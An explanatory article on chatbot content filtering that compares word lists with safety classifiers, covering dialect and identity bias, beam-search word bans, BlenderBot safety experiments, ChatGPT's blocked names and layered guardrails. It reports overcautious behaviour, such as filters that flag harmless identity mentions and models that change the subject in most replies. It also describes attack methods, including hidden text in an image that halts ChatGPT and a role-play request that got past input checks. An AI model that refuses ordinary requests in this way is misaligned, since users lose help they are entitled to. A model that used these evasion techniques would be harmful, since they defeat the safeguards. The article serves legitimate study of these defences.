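The table compares the list with the larger version of Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, in six of the eleven languages:

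| Language | List: harmless flagged | List: hateful missed | Classifier: harmless flagged | Classifier: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 60.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Mandarin | 41.5% | 54.3% | 23.0% | 24.3% |
| German | 30.6% | 83.4% | 31.0% | 15.9% |
| Polish | 13.6% | 85.0% | 31.1% | 18.6% |
| Arabic | 4.3% | 100% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% | 100% | 19.9% | 77.1% |

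*Balanced accuracy* combines the two kinds of error in one number:

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of hateful texts caught} + \text{share of harmless texts let through}\right)$$

For English, the list caught 39.3% of the hateful texts and let through 47.3% of the harmless ones, so $B$ is about 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had removed very common words such as "people" from the list. With those words restored, it caught 54.3% of the hateful texts but let through only 29.8% of the harmless ones, which lowers $B$ to about 42%. The longer list caught more hate only because it flagged more of everything. Many of its correct matches came from words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of its false positives.

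The list does worse than guessing because the test consists of the kinds of text that word lists misclassify. It would do much better on ordinary swearing. The test is fairer as a comparison between systems, and the classifier clearly beat the list in English. All three researchers have roles at a company that develops detectors of harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in showing the limits of word lists, but they used public test cases and open systems.

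The last row of the table also shows why false positives alone are a poor measure of fairness. The list flagged no harmless Hindi texts, but only because it couldn't match any Hindi text.

### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that hate-speech datasets linked offensiveness with signs of African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Sabadin and colleagues report that models trained on these data labelled tweets in this variety offensive up to twice as often as others. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told the writer's likely dialect. Some of the models' bias therefore came from the labels.

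Word lists show a similar pattern. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. Its makers had dropped every page that contained any word from a list that somebody had originally written to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine. A statistical model estimated each page's variety of English:

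| Variety of English | Pages the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Only about 31% of the removed pages belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were especially likely to be removed, although in a small sample, most pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" were sexual or offensive.

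The 42% figure may be inaccurate. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues asked three native speakers to check C4 texts that the same model had labeled African American English. Even where the model's confidence was above 90%, the speakers found features of the variety in only 23% of the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Still, in a separate count, the word list reduced every grammatical feature of African American English that the researchers looked for, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

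The percentages also don't carry over from web pages to chat messages. If each word in a text has a probability $q$ of being on the list, independently of the others, a text of $n$ words triggers the rule with probability

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If one word in every 2,000 is on the list, a 1,000-word page has about a 39% chance of triggering the rule, and a ten-word message has about a 0.5% chance. The gap between groups can persist in short messages, but the rule affects a much smaller share of them.

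Learned filters can also be biased against African American English. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the variety associated with white Americans. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran a widely used toxicity classifier on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average scores were 0.28 and 0.15, respectively. Ghimire used a model to identify the dialect and treated all the tweets as harmless, so some of the difference may reflect tweets that were offensive.

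A word list can penalise a dialect only through its vocabulary, whereas a classifier can also learn to penalise its grammar. "She at the library studying" is ordinary African American English for "She is at the library studying". A word list treats the two sentences alike because neither contains a listed word, but a classifier might not. Ghimire gives a similar example for religion, in which a classifier scored a sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman 0.68 and the same sentence about a Muslim man 0.90. With a threshold of 0.7, it would flag only the second.

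Mentions of a group can also be enough to trigger a filter. *Safety-Flag* (2026) includes a sentence in which somebody describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Two of the three language models shown flagged it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, measured this on a larger scale, using the C4 word list and three safety classifiers. The table gives the share of sentences each system flagged, by whom the sentence mentioned:

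| System | Transgender people | Cisgender people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 76.8% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 47.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

These rates are so high because every sentence had already triggered at least one of four filters, including the word list. They don't show how often the systems would flag ordinary sentences about these groups, and the selection may also have affected the gaps between them. In a smaller sample, two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged, but the researchers had deliberately included many on which the systems disagreed. The students were also deciding what belonged in training data, not what a chatbot should say.

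The same study tested a narrower list, mainly of racist and misogynist slurs. The list flagged 3.5% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 5.7% of those that mentioned cisgender people, whereas the other systems flagged mentions of transgender people more often. This suggests that the unequal errors depend heavily on what a list contains. A list of sexual vocabulary will flag many discussions of gender and sexuality, while a list of slurs may flag few of them.

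### Where a word list is the right tool

Word lists need little computation, behave predictably and are easy to inspect. Dodge and colleagues could trace the pages missing from C4 to particular words because the list was public, and anyone who disagrees with an entry can delete it and measure the effect.

Correcting a classifier is harder. Chance and Chang found that the two systems with the least visible decision criteria, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, were also the ones they couldn't steer with new instructions. But Google's ShieldGemma classifier accepts a written policy. When the researchers added that reclaimed language was allowed, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hateful ones. It flagged fewer harmless posts but got no better at telling the two uses apart, which is much the same effect as deleting a word from a list.

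An open list also lets builders check replies before they go out. Amazon monitored the socialbots for offensive replies, at first with a word list, and took a socialbot offline for at least six hours if it produced one. It gave the teams a list of offensive words based on its own profanity detector so they could remove those words first.

Lists work best on words that the chatbot never needs to say. A socialbot that talks about films doesn't need racial slurs, and if a rule rejects a candidate reply that contains one, the program can usually send another. But a chatbot that helps historians read old newspapers may have to quote words that the list forbids. Blocking users' messages can also cut them off from help, because they can't choose the name of their town or the insult they want to report.

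## Blocking offensive replies during and after generation

A builder can use four methods to keep a chatbot from sending an offensive reply. Suppose a user writes, "My brother forgot my birthday", and the model's most probable reply is "What an idiot."

If the chatbot has produced several candidate replies, the program can discard this one and send another, such as "Did he apologise?" The program can also forbid the word "idiot" while the model is still writing, so that the model has to continue some other way. If there is only one finished reply, the program can replace it with a canned reply, which is safe but probably has nothing to do with the birthday. The builder can also train the model to produce fewer insults, so that the program has fewer replies to block.

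A chatbot can use either a word list or a safety classifier to decide which finished replies to discard or replace. Banning words during generation usually relies on a list. Classifiers can also steer a model as it writes, but early methods for this were slow.

### Discarding a reply or replacing it

Discarding and replacing leave slightly different mistakes behind. Let $u$ be the share of the model's replies that are offensive, $r$ the recall of the check, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The check then flags a share

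$$F = u\,r + (1-u)\,f$$

If the program sends a canned reply whenever it blocks a candidate, a share $u(1-r)$ of its replies is still offensive. If it instead tries new candidates until one passes, and each is as likely to be offensive as the last, the share is $u(1-r)/(1-F)$.

Suppose 10% of replies are offensive, and the check catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If the chatbot replaces each flagged reply with a canned one, 2% of what users get is offensive and 9.8% is canned. If it instead discards flagged replies and tries new candidates until one passes, 2.2% is offensive and nothing is canned. Discarding looks like a good trade if each new candidate is independent of the rejected ones. However, when a user is being hateful, every candidate may be offensive, so the chatbot still needs a canned reply in reserve.

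*Viola* (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021) describes a socialbot from the University of Southern California. Several neural generators and some templates produced candidate replies, a set of checks removed the unsuitable ones, and a trained ranker selected from the rest.

Hand-written rules dealt with faults that can be defined fairly exactly in code. Neural generators sometimes get stuck in a loop, so Viola counted repeated word sequences and dropped a candidate when the count passed a limit. It also dropped candidates that were too close in meaning to something it had already said, or that described human activities, such as buying groceries for dinner. These last two checks were not pure word rules, because Viola compared meanings using embeddings and detected human activities with patterns backed up by a small trained classifier.

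The team used a separate trained classifier, Detoxify, to detect offensive language. It replaced Amazon's default classifier, which had flagged harmless remarks such as "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart". The team reports that Detoxify was more accurate on the team's own test set but gives no figures.

Cho and colleagues hoped that the ranker would learn to avoid bad candidates by itself, but kept the checks as a safety net. The best ranker picked a suitable reply on 69.5% of test turns, compared with 54.9% for picking at random. Nobody measured how Viola would have done without the checks, so the only evidence that it needed them is the ranker's weak performance.

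### Forbidding words during beam search

Many text generators use *beam search*, which keeps several unfinished replies at once instead of committing to the most probable next word. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a message $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

At each step, the program extends every unfinished reply with every possible next token and keeps only the most probable results. The number it keeps is the beam width.

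This example uses the forgotten birthday, a width of two and invented probabilities. After two words, the program has kept "What an" at 0.5 and "He must" at 0.3. After "What an", the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.7 and "oversight" 0.1. After "He must", it gives "have" 0.8. The resulting probabilities are 0.35 for "What an idiot", 0.24 for "He must have" and 0.05 for "What an oversight". The program chooses "What an idiot" because adding words to "He must have" can only lower its probability.

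With "idiot" on a forbidden list, that continuation gets a probability of zero. The program keeps "He must have" and "What an oversight". The second is complete, so the program sets it aside and extends the first:

| Finished reply | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "He must have no brain" | 0.24 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.108 |
| "What an oversight" | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.050 |
| "He must have been busy" | 0.24 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.029 |

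The chatbot insults the brother anyway, using only words that no sensible list would contain. The ban removed one word but didn't change the model's estimate of how people respond to such messages. If contempt is a likely response, the search will look for the most probable contemptuous reply that remains. This example leaves out the correction for length that real programs usually make.

A ban is also harder to apply when a word spans several tokens. If "idiot" is split into the tokens "idi" and "ot", the program has to forbid "ot" only after "idi", because forbidding "idi" outright would also rule out "idiom".

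### What forbidden lists achieved with BlenderBot

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook tested such bans on BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). BlenderBot had learned from Reddit discussions and then from politer conversations written by paid workers. It used a beam width of ten.

The researchers had BlenderBot and other models reply to 2,000 conversations from Reddit. They counted how many replies contained an offensive word from a list and how many an existing safety classifier flagged. One list of forbidden words came from ParlAI, Facebook's software for chatbot research, and another came from Carnegie Mellon University.

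| Source of the replies | Contained a listed word | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| BlenderBot, ParlAI list forbidden | 0% | 9.1% |
| BlenderBot, Carnegie Mellon list forbidden | 0% | 7.9% |
| BlenderBot, gendered words forbidden | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| DialoGPT | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| DialoGPT, at least 20 tokens | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Reddit users | 8.8% | 16.5% |

The bans blocked the listed words as intended but did very little to reduce offence. BlenderBot used a listed word in 34 replies, while the classifier flagged 200. At least 166 of the flagged replies therefore contained no listed word for a ban to remove.

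Rewording can account for some of the rest. Forbidding the ParlAI list reduced the number of flagged replies by only 18. If the classifier had flagged all 34 replies with listed words, and the ban changed only those, it still flagged about 16 of the new versions. The Carnegie Mellon list reduced the total by 42, presumably because it contains offensive words that the ParlAI list lacks.

Forbidding the list of gendered words, which wasn't aimed at offensive language, reduced the flagged share to 9.4%, almost as far as the ParlAI list did. Some of this drop may be real, since hostile remarks about women often contain gendered words. But it also suggests that any ban that disturbs the search may change which replies the classifier flags, so the fall from 10.0% to 9.1% is weak evidence that the ParlAI list helped at all.

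Xu and colleagues had hoped that banning certain phrases would do little harm to the conversation because the model could find others. It apparently did, since the score for overlap between its replies and human ones fell only from 0.182 to 0.181. But the model can also find other ways to be rude, using phrases that aren't banned.

The researchers then dropped the method, so nobody rated its replies. The comparison depends on a classifier that makes mistakes, and some of the replies it flagged were probably harmless. But the banned words appeared in 1.7% of the replies and the classifier flagged 10%, so the classifier would have to be very wrong for the ban to have solved the problem.

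### A model that learned from filtered data

A builder can apply a word list earlier, to the training data, and hope that the model never learns to be offensive. Microsoft did this with DialoGPT, which it trained on 147 million conversations from Reddit (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019, *DIALOGPT*). The team left out many forums likely to contain offensive material and removed examples in which the reply matched a phrase on a large blocklist.

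DialoGPT hardly ever used a listed word, but the classifier flagged 21.4% of its replies, more than twice BlenderBot's share. The models differed in size and training, so this wasn't a controlled test. A fairer comparison is with a version of BlenderBot trained only on Reddit. That version used listed words more often than DialoGPT, in 4.9% of its replies, but the classifier flagged slightly fewer of its replies (19.3%).

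The filter's design may explain part of this, because it looked for offensive phrases in the reply the model was to imitate, not in the message before it. If one Reddit user wrote something hateful and another answered "I agree", the exchange could stay in the data. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a user says that old people are gross, and DialoGPT answers, "They are gross."

Making DialoGPT write at least 20 tokens cut the share of flagged replies to 10.0% without changing its training. But in response to ordinary small talk, the longer replies were flagged more often, at 7.9% instead of 4.4%. Microsoft evidently did not trust the filter alone, since it held back the code for generating replies because the outputs were occasionally toxic.

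### Replacing a flagged reply

Xu and colleagues got much better results by leaving the model unchanged and adding a separate classifier that checked both the user's message and BlenderBot's reply. If the classifier flagged either, the chatbot offered to talk about something else, choosing from 1,087 safe subjects. For example, when one user mocked old people, the chatbot offered to discuss the musician Gary Numan.

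To test this, the researchers paid people to provoke chatbots into saying something offensive. At first many workers simply swore. The researchers then suggested asking open questions about sensitive subjects instead, and the chatbots gave offensive replies more often, even though the workers wrote fewer offensive messages. A word list that checks only for swearing would help least against the more effective attacks.

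The workers produced 5,784 conversations. The researchers set aside 180 for the test, had each system reply, and asked three people to judge every reply. They also counted how often each system changed the subject in separate, friendly conversations. Other raters compared pairs of these friendly conversations and said which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time, so 50% in the last column means a system was as appealing as plain BlenderBot.

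| System | Acceptable under attack | Changed the subject in friendly chat | Preferred to plain BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% | – | – |
| With an earlier safety classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% | 55% |
| With a new safety classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| With a classifier trained on attacks | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |
| With a topic classifier | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |
| With the new safety and topic classifiers | 92.2% | 8.0% | 50% |
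| With the attack-trained and topic classifiers | 96.6% | 4.8% | 51% |

The rise from 55.0% to 87.2% is large, equal to about 58 of the 180 conversations. Part of it comes from checking the user's message, because a chatbot that refuses to engage with any flagged message doesn't have to check whether its own reply would have been offensive.

Training the classifier on attacks raised the score to 94.4%. This classifier could read earlier turns, but that wasn't the main reason for its success. The researchers measured classifiers with an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

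$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A classifier of the same size without this training scored 60.7 on attacks it hadn't seen. With the training, the score rose to 78.3 when the classifier saw only a shortened context and to 80.8 when it saw several turns. The training examples therefore made more difference than the extra context. However, the test attacks came from the same project as the training attacks, so new kinds of provocation might be harder to detect.

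A safety classifier can block more attacks without blocking more friendly conversation. Of the safety classifiers, the one trained on attacks did best under attack, and it changed the subject in only about one friendly reply in 330. Simply lowering a classifier's threshold usually blocks more of both. The attack-trained classifier's examples of people talking to chatbots were closer to what it had to classify than the online comments in the older training data.

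The exact rates for friendly chat are less reliable. The combination in the last row changed the subject less often than the topic classifier alone (4.8% against 8.0%), even though adding a classifier cannot reduce the number of flags on the same conversations. The drop must come from differences between the conversations, since each system had its own. Chance may also have affected the gap between 2.6% and 0.3%.

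The attack-trained classifier missed some attacks. When a user asked BlenderBot whether it would kill someone if nobody could see, it replied that this was a tough question and that it didn't know if it could do it. A rule blocking the word "kill" would have caught this exchange, but also many harmless ones.

### Avoiding whole topics

A reply can cause trouble without being offensive, for instance by giving bad medical advice. Xu and colleagues therefore built a topic classifier to keep BlenderBot away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships. They trained it to predict which kind of Reddit forum a discussion came from, which avoided having people label the messages. Pairs of workers then held conversations about these subjects to test it:

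| Topic | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| Religion | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Drugs | 89.0% | 79.7% |
| Medical advice | 82.4% | 70.8% |
| Sex and relationships | 77.7% | 32.1% |

Recall in the last row is probably low because the training data came from sexual forums, while the workers' conversations were about dating. A safety classifier flagged only 9.6% of all the test examples, so it could not have replaced the topic classifier.

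The combination of classifiers did best under attack, but its 2.2-point gain over the attack-trained classifier amounts to about four conversations. Used alone, the topic classifier was the only one of these that made BlenderBot significantly less appealing. Raters didn't show this dislike when it was combined with a safety classifier, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They preferred to use the safety classifier without it. That seems right for a general chatbot, because most people who mention religion or a headache are not asking for anything harmful.

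### Training the model so that less needs blocking

Anyone who downloads an open model can remove a separate classifier. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried to change the model itself.

They first filtered the training data as Microsoft had done, but with a classifier instead of a word list, and trained smaller models with 400 million parameters on the result. Removing each example with an offensive message or reply left 70% of the data and cut the share of the model's replies that were flagged from 15.9% to 5.8%. Removing all posts by any author with more than 12% offensive posts left only 30% of the data, but 11.1% of replies were still flagged. Many offensive posts evidently came from people who were usually polite. After both models had also trained on politer conversations, their flagged shares were about equal, at 6.8% and 6.4%.

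A model trained without examples of abuse may respond to it poorly, and it may repeat the user's words. Facebook's researchers therefore tried keeping the offensive examples and changing the replies. If the classifier flagged an exchange, they replaced the reply with an offer to change the subject, and the model learned to imitate these new replies. They called this "baked-in" safety because the finished model needs no classifier.

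On the Reddit conversations, this training lowered BlenderBot's flagged share from 10.0% to 0.9%, a far bigger drop than any word ban achieved. But the model did so by changing the subject in 66.1% of its replies. In adversarial conversations, people found 75.6% of its replies acceptable, compared with 87.2% when the classifier itself checked each message and reply, so the model had learned only part of the classifier's judgement.

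Another version had this training from the beginning instead of as a final stage. It changed the subject in 97.2% of its replies to Reddit conversations but in only 68.3% under attack, possibly because it had learned to recognise Reddit's style more than offensive content. Neither version changed the subject in friendly conversations, so the training did little harm there.

Other forms of training gave good results in some tests, but not when people attacked the models. On Reddit data, adding a "calm" style label to a small model's input lowered the share of its replies that were flagged from 16.1% to 3.8%. In the attacks, 60.0% of its calm replies were acceptable, compared with 62.2% for a similar model without the label.

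The researchers got a similar result by using a word list to label which training replies contained gendered words, then asking the model for replies without them. This cut the share of replies flagged from 10.0% to 5.3%, while forbidding gendered words during generation cut it only to 9.4%. A word list may therefore be more useful for labelling examples than for banning words. But only 55.6% of the replies were acceptable under attack, almost the same as for plain BlenderBot.

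### Teaching BlenderBot 3 when to use a canned reply

Facebook's parent company, Meta, put a much larger successor, BlenderBot 3, online in August 2022. A safety classifier checked its replies, and the chatbot gave a canned reply in place of any that were flagged. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) found that about 30% of users were hostile or tried to trick the chatbot. Even with the classifier in place, people judged 2.4% of BlenderBot's replies to these users inappropriate, compared with 0.6% of its replies to other users.

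Retraining the classifier with examples from the public conversations raised its F1 score on such examples from 51.4 to 98.4. The old score is unfairly low because the old classifier was in use when Meta collected the conversations, so any offensive replies that users saw were ones it had missed. On an older set of deliberately difficult examples, the new classifier scored 78.7, lower than the old one's 86.2.

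The researchers also tried several ways of training a 3-billion-parameter version to give safe replies. The table gives the share of replies that a model trained to predict people's ratings scored as good, and the share that the new safety classifier labeled safe in the most hostile conversations.

| Training | Good | Safe in hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 64.2% |
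| Training on ratings | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| Ratings, and discouraging unsafe replies | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| Ratings, and one canned reply | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| Ratings, and varied canned replies | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| The same, and discouraging canned replies in safe conversations | 90.4% | 99.6% |

Training the model to avoid unsafe replies made it incoherent without making it much safer. The training didn't provide alternatives to the replies it discouraged, and a word ban has the same problem.

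A single canned reply made the model safe but nearly useless, because the model used it in every conversation. The researchers then wrote templates that named the sensitive subject, so that the reply had some connection to the message, and trained the model not to use them in harmless conversations. With both changes, the model conversed as well as the one trained only on ratings.

The safety figures are probably too high, because the classifier that chose which training examples to change also scored the results, and canned replies presumably always pass. Xu and colleagues themselves warned in 2020 that a chatbot will look perfect if its built-in classifier is also used to evaluate it. No people rated these versions for safety, and the researchers still recommended using a separate classifier in practice. The full-size model they released was trained on ratings, but they don't say it was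 also trained in this way to give canned replies.

### The names ChatGPT couldn't write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped working when they mentioned the name David Mayer. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the name ended the chat wherever it appeared in a message, and that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT would begin to answer, then erase what it had written and display an error message.

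Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the halts to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The names caused no trouble for developers who used OpenAI's models through its API, so the models could write them and the block was part of the ChatGPT product. This was a harsher form of replacement than a canned reply, which lets the conversation continue.

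The filter probably began with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had generated false statements that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed wrongdoing. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter them out. ChatGPT had also generated a false account of a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley. But complaints don't explain every case. Zittrain said he had never asked for a block, and ChatGPT could still write the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation.

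OpenAI first said ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said one of its tools had flagged the name "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed that block in early December. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that other names still caused errors afterward.

A word list can easily find a name, but the harm came from false claims about a person, and a list can't separate these from true ones. Blocking a name also affects everyone who shares it. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Name matching had already caused problems for one David Mayer, a theatre professor who died in 2023. According to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), he had trouble with travel and payments because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used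 his name. OpenAI wouldn't say whether his case was connected with the block.

Anyone who knew a blocked name could also use it to stop ChatGPT for other people. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint letters in a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner might keep ChatGPT from reading a page this way. A user would have had little chance of finding out why ChatGPT had stopped. When The New York Times asked ChatGPT about the earlier block, it replied that it wasn't sure what had happened and could normally mention any name.

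In *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (16 December 2024), Turley argued that companies have little reason to correct such blocks and that a remedy would probably require legislation. He asked whether people should have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten. It is unclear whether ChatGPT still blocks any of these names in late 2026.

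## Using a word list and a classifier together

A builder who uses both a word list and a safety classifier must decide what the program does when only one of them flags a message. The program can block a message if either flags it, which catches more offensive messages, or only if both do, which blocks fewer harmless ones.

### The arithmetic of two filters

Suppose 10,000 messages arrive and 100 of them are offensive. The word list catches 30% of the offensive messages and flags 1% of the harmless ones. The classifier catches 80% and flags 2%. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each group, so the classifier is equally likely to misjudge a message whether or not the list does.

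If $r_L$ is the recall of the list and $r_C$ that of the classifier, the combined recall is

$$r_{\text{either}} = 1-(1-r_L)(1-r_C) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{both}} = r_L\,r_C$$

With the "either" rule, an offensive message gets through only if both filters miss it. This happens to 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of them, so the rule catches 86 of every 100. The same formula gives a false positive rate of 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98%, or about 295 of the 9,900 harmless messages.

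| The program blocks a message if | Offensive messages caught | Harmless messages blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list flags it | 30 | 99 | 23% |
| The classifier flags it | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| Either flags it | 86 | 295 | 23% |
| Both flag it | 24 | 2 | 92% |

Adding the list to the classifier with the "either" rule catches 6 more offensive messages and blocks 97 more harmless ones, or about 16 for each extra catch. On its own, the list blocks only about 3 harmless messages for each offensive one. It does worse as an addition because the classifier already catches 24 of the 30 offensive messages that the list catches. A builder should first check whether lowering the classifier's threshold would catch the same 86 messages while blocking fewer harmless ones.

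The "both" rule is almost always right when it blocks something, but it misses 76 of the 100 offensive messages. It would suit a drastic step such as closing a user's account.

### When both make the same mistakes

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose the classifier catches 80 of 100 offensive messages and the word list catches 30. If the list catches only messages that the classifier also catches, blocking a message when either flags it catches 80, and blocking only when both flag it catches 30. If the list instead catches all 20 that the classifier misses, the "either" rule catches 100 and the "both" rule catches 10. The two totals always add up to 110, so more overlap helps the "both" rule and hurts the "either" rule by the same amount.

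The "both" rule can lose most of its precision when the two filters wrongly flag the same harmless messages. A word such as "kill" triggers the list and can also mislead a classifier that has learned the keyword shortcut. Stranisci and colleagues measured how often the C4 word list agreed with three safety classifiers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.25 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.50 for both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. If agreement were 0.50 on the invented harmless messages, both filters would flag about 75 of them instead of 2, and the precision of the "both" rule would fall from 92% to about 24%.

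This is only an illustration, because the measured agreement includes shared correct results as well as shared mistakes. The narrower list of slurs agreed only weakly with every classifier, so the overlap depends on which words a list contains.

An extra filter is less useful if it misses the same messages as the existing safeguards. Many chatbots already refuse harmful requests, so a safety classifier helps most with those the chatbot would answer. In one comparison in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Qwen3Guard caught 63% of the harmful requests that a chatbot refused but only 27% of those it answered. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 66% of the refused requests and 65% of the answered ones, so a classifier doesn't necessarily miss the same requests as the chatbot.

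### What "either" rules did in tests

*GLiGuard* tests an "either" rule inside a single model, without a word list. The model predicts whether a message is unsafe and separately predicts the kind of harm. Blocking a message if either prediction indicated harm raised the average F1 score from 87.0 to 87.7. The score rose 4.3 points on a set of plainly harmful prompts but fell 4.0 points on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which has more borderline cases. Adding a third prediction, about attempts to trick the chatbot, increased the loss on that benchmark to 6.1 points and lowered the average to 87.3.

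False positives also increase as more safeguards are added. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an unprotected chatbot refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. With one safeguard, between 8 and 39 prompts went unanswered, depending on the safeguard. With six safeguards, any one of which could block an answer, 56 went unanswered.

Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's safety classifier, offers a similar choice. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training one model that leaned towards "unsafe" and another that leaned towards "safe", then labelling texts "controversial" where the two models disagreed. The finished classifier can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode, much like "either") or as safe (loose mode, much like "both"). On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, labelled fairly permissively, the largest version scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode.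 On the Aegis benchmark, which is labelled more strictly, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The better rule therefore depends on what the builder counts as unsafe.

### How the Educational Guardrail System divides its word list

Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the Educational Guardrail System (*EGS*), which surrounds a chatbot for school pupils and, they say, is already used in a real product. The system treats some words as grounds for blocking and others as evidence that needs confirmation.

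The team collected about 20,000 keywords. Blocking every message that contained one would stop many ordinary questions, so the team ranked them by how strongly they were associated with unsafe texts. The score of a word $w$ is

$$S(w) = \frac{\big(N_{\text{unsafe}}(w)+\alpha\big)\,/\,\big(N_{\text{unsafe}}(\neg w)+\alpha\big)}{\big(N_{\text{safe}}(w)+\alpha\big)\,/\,\big(N_{\text{safe}}(\neg w)+\alpha\big)}$$

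Here $N_{\text{unsafe}}(w)$ is the number of unsafe examples that contain the word, $N_{\text{unsafe}}(\neg w)$ is the number that don't, and the other two terms are the corresponding counts for safe examples. The constant $\alpha$ is usually 1. A score of 1 means the word is equally common in safe and unsafe texts.

Suppose there are 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe examples. "Pipe bomb" appears in 39 unsafe ones and no safe ones, while "shoot" appears in 59 unsafe ones and 39 safe ones:

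$$S(\text{pipe bomb}) = \frac{40/962}{1/1001} \approx 41.6 \qquad\qquad S(\text{shoot}) = \frac{60/942}{40/962} \approx 1.5$$

"Shoot" appears in more unsafe texts than "pipe bomb" but has a much lower score, because it is also common in safe ones. Without $\alpha$, the score for "pipe bomb" would require dividing by zero, since it appears in no safe texts. The constant also limits the scores of rare words, so a word that appears in one unsafe text and no safe ones scores only about 2.

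The team tried the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the ranking and found that 5%, about 1,000 keywords, gave the best F1 score. Experts then edited this selection, with the help of feedback from the live product, and ended up with 350 entries that block a message immediately. They removed or gave less weight to phrases like "hate speech", which scored high but also appeared in questions such as how hate speech differs from free speech.

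The remaining keywords need confirmation from a classifier. Fei and colleagues don't say exactly how the program combines a keyword with the classifier's score. The classifier can already block a message by itself, so one of these keywords changes the outcome only if it lowers the score needed to block the message.

### The middle band

The classifier scores each sentence of a message from 0 to 1, and the program uses the highest score. This prevents harmless sentences in a long message from masking a harmful one, but, as with a word list, longer messages are more likely to cause a false positive.

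The program blocks a message if its score is above 0.92 and sends it straight to the chatbot if the score is 0.04 or lower. The team chose these thresholds by trying 100 values for each and keeping the pair with the best F1 score on validation data. This search optimized detection and did not measure whether pupils got good answers.

A small language model sorts messages between the thresholds into seven categories: bullying and hate, mental illness, misinformation and fraud, rule-breaking, sexual content, dangerous substances, and violence and illegal activity. Messages that fit none of these go into an eighth category, "safe". Each of the first seven has a prompt with instructions on what the chatbot should refuse, which risks it should explain and what it should offer instead. Under the bullying prompt, for example, the chatbot should reject the behaviour firmly but also consider whether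 the pupil feels hurt or excluded.

This middle band is the best idea in EGS. Because EGS routes these messages instead of blocking them, it can set the lower threshold very cautiously. However, the router must choose a single category, even when a pupil needs help with both bullying and thoughts of self-harm. Fei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Another classifier checks the reply in pieces of 512 tokens and stops generation if it flags one. In one example, a pupil told the chatbot to act as a drama coach and asked how to make realistic wounds on their own body. The checks on the message let this through, and the chatbot began giving instructions, but the output classifier blocked the reply. Because this classifier checks each piece separately, it can miss harm that only becomes clear across several pieces.

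### EGS against current safety classifiers
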